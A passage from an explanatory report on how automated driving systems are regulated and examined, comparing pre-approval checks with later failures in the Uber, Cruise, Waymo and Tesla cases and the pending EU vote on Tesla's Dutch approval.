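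NHTSA has considered closing this gap for years. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency asked for comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of these systems. In January 2026, it asked about the draft GTR, including whether the tests were technically feasible, whether they conflicted with American standards and how they would affect innovation. AAMVA (2026), the association of state officials who register vehicles and license drivers, supported the draft's focus on performance.

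The United States supported the GTR, but this doesn't commit it to European-style approval. It could require developers to write a safety case and let them certify it themselves. Investigators could then examine the safety case after a crash, but there would be no independent check before one. Even this requirement is not close to adoption. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027. Planned topics include safety cases, safety management and advanced testing. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on automated vehicles, in 2017, but the Senate never did. A 2026 House bill with the same name would make a safety case compulsory.

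China takes part in the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so an approval under Regulation No. 185 doesn't apply there. Its industry ministry decides which vehicles may enter the market, and has admitted the first cars with automated driving through pilot programmes such as the one in Beijing. Manufacturers also need the ministry's approval for over-the-air updates to automated driving functions. At GRVA's meeting in January 2026, China's delegate said that the corresponding national regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds "more detailed provisions". More detailed rules would make decisions easier to compare, but they would also give developers a clearer target to train their systems for.

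## What have approvals and failures shown about these checks?

In four cases between 2018 and 2026, we can compare the checks made in advance with the faults found later. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each operated an ADS. Tesla's system in Europe is driver assistance, so the authority there approved a car together with a human who supervises it.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental ADS killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No authority had assessed the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later criticised Arizona's oversight and found that federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an ADS.

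Uber relied on a human operator to prevent crashes, but she was looking at her phone. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its operators from two to one per car less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

Uber's crash record gave no warning. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Uber's cars hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, when an operator was steering.

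Investigators used the car's logs to find out what the software had done. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
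| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels did so much damage because the system was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It then relied on assumptions about the new label, for example that a bicycle follows its lane and an unknown object stays where it is. When the radar first detected her, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres at its normal braking limit of 7 m/s².

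Uber also chose to delay emergency braking by one more second, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had time to act. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the car would only slow down gradually and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the later limit, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Volvo's emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber's system switched it off while driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

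An examiner could have found all of this without looking inside a neural network. The rules for discarding positions and delaying the brakes were part of the design, so anyone reading the design documents could have asked what happens when an object's label changes. A track test with an ordinary dummy might have missed the problem, because the system could predict the path of a pedestrian who was not at a crossing as long as it kept recognising her as a pedestrian. The examiner would have needed to use a dummy with a bicycle, and the design documents would have been a good reason to do so.

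NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety plan, and an auditor who asked to see one would have discovered this. The board recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in its reply.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake immediately in emergencies. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and told investigators that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults in this crash. But its engineers knew the details of the crash when they changed the software, and Uber ran the simulation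 itself, so a regulator can infer little from the result about how the car would respond to a different pedestrian.

### Would an end-to-end network leave the same record?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe timeline because Uber's system was modular. It stored a label and a predicted path for each object, and the planner used them. An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce either. Its log might contain only the camera images, the car's speed and the path chosen at each moment, so investigators could see when the car began to react but not how the system had classified the pedestrian.

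Some end-to-end systems also output a list of objects, for instance to show on a screen. Investigators would have to check that this list affects the driving before treating it as they treated Uber's labels, because the network might plan a path through a pedestrian who appears on the screen.

Investigators could still rerun a saved copy of the network on the recorded sensor data, with the bicycle removed or the pedestrian moved to a crossing. If the network braked for her only when the bicycle was removed, they would have strong evidence that the bicycle had affected its braking. But they would have to suspect the bicycle first, whereas the Tempe investigators could see the changing labels in the log. Edited images may also affect a network in ways that a real scene would not.

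The bigger difference is in how the fault is repaired. Uber's engineers could change the rule that discarded earlier positions, and anyone with access to the code could confirm the change. With an end-to-end network, they would probably add similar scenes to the training data and retrain the network. Only new tests could show whether retraining had fixed the fault and whether it had made anything else worse.

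Uber's logs showed that the perception system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, but not why. Investigators also depended on Uber for the data and for a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Uber's chief of staff and an adviser from Volvo were members of the group that prepared the automation report. Investigators need such help to understand an unfamiliar system, but they can rely on it only if the company is honest.

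### What Cruise did and what it disclosed

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had permits from two California agencies. In August 2023, one of them, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The agencies relied largely on Cruise's own documents and declarations.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her forward underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

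The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers and found that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it began to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is dangerous, but here the car started moving without first locating the woman.

Many scenario tests record only whether the car avoids a collision, so they end before this fault could appear. To find it, an examiner would have had to continue the test after the impact, with a dummy lying partly under the car. A reviewer of the safety case might have found the problem with less effort by asking how the car would detect a person underneath it before pulling over. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash.

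Cruise's failure to disclose began the next day, when its staff met officials and played a video of the crash. Staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but that connection problems had probably interfered.

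A bad connection may explain what officials saw at a meeting, but it can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and paid a further $500,000.

The two failures call for different remedies. Cruise could use a software update to correct how the car behaves after a crash, and an examiner could test the update. Cruise's incomplete account gave the authorities reason to doubt everything else the company had told them, including evidence they could not check. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both public safety and misrepresentation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

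The case also shows a weakness of reconstruction from logs. Even if a log is complete and accurate, a company that decides which part to show can mislead the authority. The DMV discovered what was missing because another agency had different information.

### Waymo and the school buses

American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to stop. Under federal self-certification, no authority had tested them with a school bus before they went into service. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta.

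The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document 19 violations, reported them to NHTSA, and asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children get on and off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the violations came after a 5 November letter from Waymo assuring it about software updates. Tanya Topka of NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo in a 24 November email, titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had suspended service at those times and whether it had an appropriate fix.

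Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but it had already updated all of them by 17 November, according to Carscoops. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

The fixes did not stop the violations. Austin's count had reached 23 by January, and the district said violations had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but that can't explain new ones in January. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, with Waymo and the school district as parties.

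A car might pass a bus because it doesn't detect the flashing lights, because it detects them but plans badly, or because a remote worker gives it bad advice. The number of violations isn't enough to identify the cause. Logs should help, but until investigators publish a cause, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the next fix addresses it.

A test for stopped school buses would have been easy to write. A car meets them in only a small part of its total mileage, but traffic codes commonly cover them and they are a regular sight on American streets on weekday mornings. An examiner who built scenarios from traffic law would have included one, then varied the lighting, the angle of the bus and the traffic around it. The problem therefore isn't a good example of the heavy tail of unknown surprises that worries Koopman.

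Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses are a good example of what crash statistics leave out. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to Waymo's crash count. Even if one of these violations had injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen only from 183 to 184, and the reduction relative to human drivers would still be 82%. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and we can't say whether Waymo's cars did so more often without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. A regulator can still require a company to correct a repeated violation of a known rule.

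A school district can also use the bus cameras to check a fix quickly. If a fleet averaged one violation a week in term time and that rate stayed the same, it would have only about a 5% chance of going three weeks without one, so three clean weeks would be fairly strong evidence of improvement. Comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles, but with the cameras a district could show within weeks that the problem remained.

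### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down but kept going. Nobody was hurt.

The perception system had therefore worked at least in part. The fault lay in the decision to continue, so the car would have passed a test that only checked whether it could detect floodwater. In February 2026, two months before the incident, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac as an example of what its learned simulator could generate. Having a simulator that can generate floods doesn't ensure that anyone has tested the right kind of flood or decided what the car should do. The correct action depends on the water's depth and speed, which are hard to judge from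 the surface.

Waymo responded faster than it did in the school bus case. On the same day, it restricted operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation system, according to NHTSA (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported on 12 May that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but that engineers were still working on a permanent fix.

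Restricting operation is a cruder remedy than new software, but an examiner can check it more easily. If cars stay away from a road during heavy rain, nobody has to show that they would recognise impassable water there. The restrictions still depend on forecasts and maps, so they would not keep cars out of a flood in an unexpected place. Waymo could have offered Austin a similar temporary restriction at school times, though it would have lost some business.

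### What a recall corrects

Under self-certification, a company often gives the authority its first formal description of a particular fault when it files a recall. A recall has some advantages over an approval because it concerns behaviour that has occurred on real roads, is public, and applies to every affected vehicle. If the fix is a software update, the company can install it across the whole fleet in days, whereas owners of ordinary cars may ignore a recall for years.

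Replacing a cracked part removes the crack, but a record that all 3,067 cars have a new version of a learned driving system, however quickly they got it, shows only that the update was installed. By that measure, the Austin case would have looked complete in November. To find out whether a recall worked, an authority needs to measure the behaviour itself, for example by comparing the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses before and after the update.

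A recall also covers only the fault that somebody noticed. After the Atlanta incident, it was obvious to look at school buses elsewhere but much less obvious to look at floods. We therefore can't tell from Waymo's two recalls how many other faults of this kind remain. The recalls do show that a fleet with a very good average record can still mishandle situations that most licensed drivers understand.

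### What the Dutch authority approved

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave a provisional EU type approval to a system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions. The driver may take both hands off the wheel in the Netherlands but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. A cabin camera monitors the driver's attention. RDW stresses that a car with this system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

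The ordinary rules for such systems are in UN Regulation No. 171, which the system does not fully meet. RDW used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology if there is evidence of equivalent safety. In Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of its evidence, the company lists five requested exemptions:

- The system may start manoeuvres on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel.
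- It may do the same on other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if the driver has just received a warning about inattention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation permits.
- It may exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

Tesla argues that its neural network is incompatible with rules-based regulation because it learns from human driving and chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". This explains why the network may not follow a written rule by itself, but the car still can, because a conventional program can cap the speed that the network requests and another can ask the driver to hold the wheel. Most of these exemptions concern what Tesla wants the product to do, and using a neural network doesn't make them necessary.

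RDW examined Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the statistics. It examined the system much more thoroughly than any authority examined Uber's car.

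But outsiders can't assess the result, because RDW published the amount of testing and its conclusion but not the pass criteria or the results. It explained that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it was saying "at least as safe". Both times it cited strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, so its comparison doesn't show how well the network drives by itself.

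By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system, "without any relevant incidents" according to RDW. At the American death rate used earlier, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of safety. The absence of any injury would be much stronger evidence, but RDW doesn't define "relevant incidents". It now requires monthly instead of yearly reports.

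### Tesla's figures

Tesla reports that major collision rates in North America were 40 to 69% lower with its system, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The sample covers nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. But Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust the figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. If people switch the system on mainly when driving is easy, it will seem safer than it is.

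The human supervisor complicates the comparison further. If the network steers towards a cyclist and the driver corrects it, there is no collision, and the trip counts in the system's favour. That is reasonable for judging whether the car and driver together are safe, but it would be a serious mistake to use the same figure as evidence that the network could drive unsupervised.

Tesla also reports more than 793,000 miles of test driving in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate of such collisions is below about 3.8 per million miles. The national American figure cited earlier was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the European tests can't establish by themselves that the system is better than an average driver, especially as engineers were supervising it.

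The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation in which seven traffic-safety researchers criticised Tesla for comparing cars driven by its engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Because it had so few European miles, Tesla had relied on substitutes for crash data, such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use. Hard braking is somewhat related to danger, but a driver who indicates reliably may still fail to notice a pedestrian.

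Tesla's evidence that drivers stay attentive has a similar weakness. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, only 2.5% (still almost 13 million) came within seven seconds after an attention warning. This figure reflects only the inattention that the monitoring system detects. A driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else, or who has fooled the camera, triggers no warning.

### The objections from other countries

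The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology already required in EU cars. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and how RDW had assessed drivers' tendency to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. ETSC told ministers in a June letter that it still considered the public evidence insufficient to support RDW's claim of a safety benefit.

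Part of the dispute is about speed. Drivers could originally set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports on a July test by the Belgian organisation Johanna.be in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The system broke the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road and often displayed the wrong limit. It also tried to overtake cyclists in streets where they have priority.

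Those results combine two kinds of problem. One is a technical fault, the display of a wrong limit, which more testing can measure. The other is a setting that lets the driver exceed a correctly detected limit. That setting works as designed, and testing cannot settle whether it should be legal. Tesla's answer on speed is a study of 708 European samples in which its system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. The car was therefore usually speeding along with other traffic, which may reduce conflicts with other cars but does little to protect someone crossing the road.

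Tesla also changed the system in November, with RDW's approval. It reduced the maximum speed margin to 10%, made the setting return to zero at each start, introduced earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC objects that Regulation No. 171 forbids any such margin. Sweden's transport administration wanted the ability to exceed speed limits removed altogether, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

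ETSC's other main objection is that people find it hard to watch a system that rarely needs them. The Tempe crash showed this with an operator who was paid to watch, and Tesla's customers get no comparable training. Tesla replies that it is wrong to judge the system only by its manoeuvres, because driver monitoring, warnings and education are part of its safety design. This is a fair description of driver assistance, but it means the approval depends as much on evidence about people as on evidence about the network.

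Countries have reached different conclusions about what drivers must do. Italy recognised the Dutch approval in November but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers in the two countries therefore use the same software differently, so Dutch data on hands-free use don't fully apply to Italy. Finland's authority, Traficom (2026), made its own assessment, with particular attention to Finnish conditions, before recognising the approval.

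Payment for the examination also drew criticism. According to the Reuters investigation, Tesla urged RDW to start quickly and disputed a €365,000 invoice, and RDW offered to do a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. The emails don't prove that it lowered its standard, but without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to rule that out.

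### The vote in Brussels

An EU committee of national experts has to decide whether the Dutch approval may apply throughout the Union, but it had not voted as of early December 2026. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the matter is on the agenda for 15 December for half an hour, "with possible vote". The committee may therefore postpone the decision again.

EU approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, calculates that the 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports EU approval, would bring the share to 47.1%, and adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, still short of the threshold. Countries that have recognised the approval nationally can still vote against it at EU level.

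If the committee rejects the proposal, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national recognitions based on it would end too. If the committee agrees, the Commission must take steps to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected. The vote will show whether enough governments accept the evidence and the exemptions, but it won't add evidence about how the system drives.

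### Where the evidence came from

| Case | The model | Logs | Road data | The company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | None published | Labels, predicted paths and delayed braking | 37 earlier incidents that gave no warning | One operator and no formal safety plan |
| Cruise | None published | Video and the misread impact | The crash itself | Dragging left out of reports |
| Waymo, school buses | None published | Cause still under investigation | Cameras on the buses | Service continued at school times |
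| Waymo, flooding | None published | Water detected before the car continued | One car in a flood | Operation restricted the same day |
| Tesla | Cited by Tesla as a reason for exemptions | Fleet data on collisions and driver warnings | RDW's tests and the drives in Brussels | Speed margin reduced after objections |

The published explanations of these failures came from logs, never from an analysis of a network's weights. The networks may still have been at fault, because investigators tend to find causes in the records they can read. In Uber's log, they could see the discarded positions but not why the classification was unstable. As more of the driving moves into a single network, logs may explain a smaller share of the causes.

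People outside the companies found some of the most useful road data. The school district in Austin and the organisation in Brussels each looked for one specific behaviour that could be checked against a traffic rule, so neither needed access to the software or millions of miles of driving. For a fault like Cruise's, which happened underneath the car after a crash, an authority has to rely much more on what the company records and hands over.
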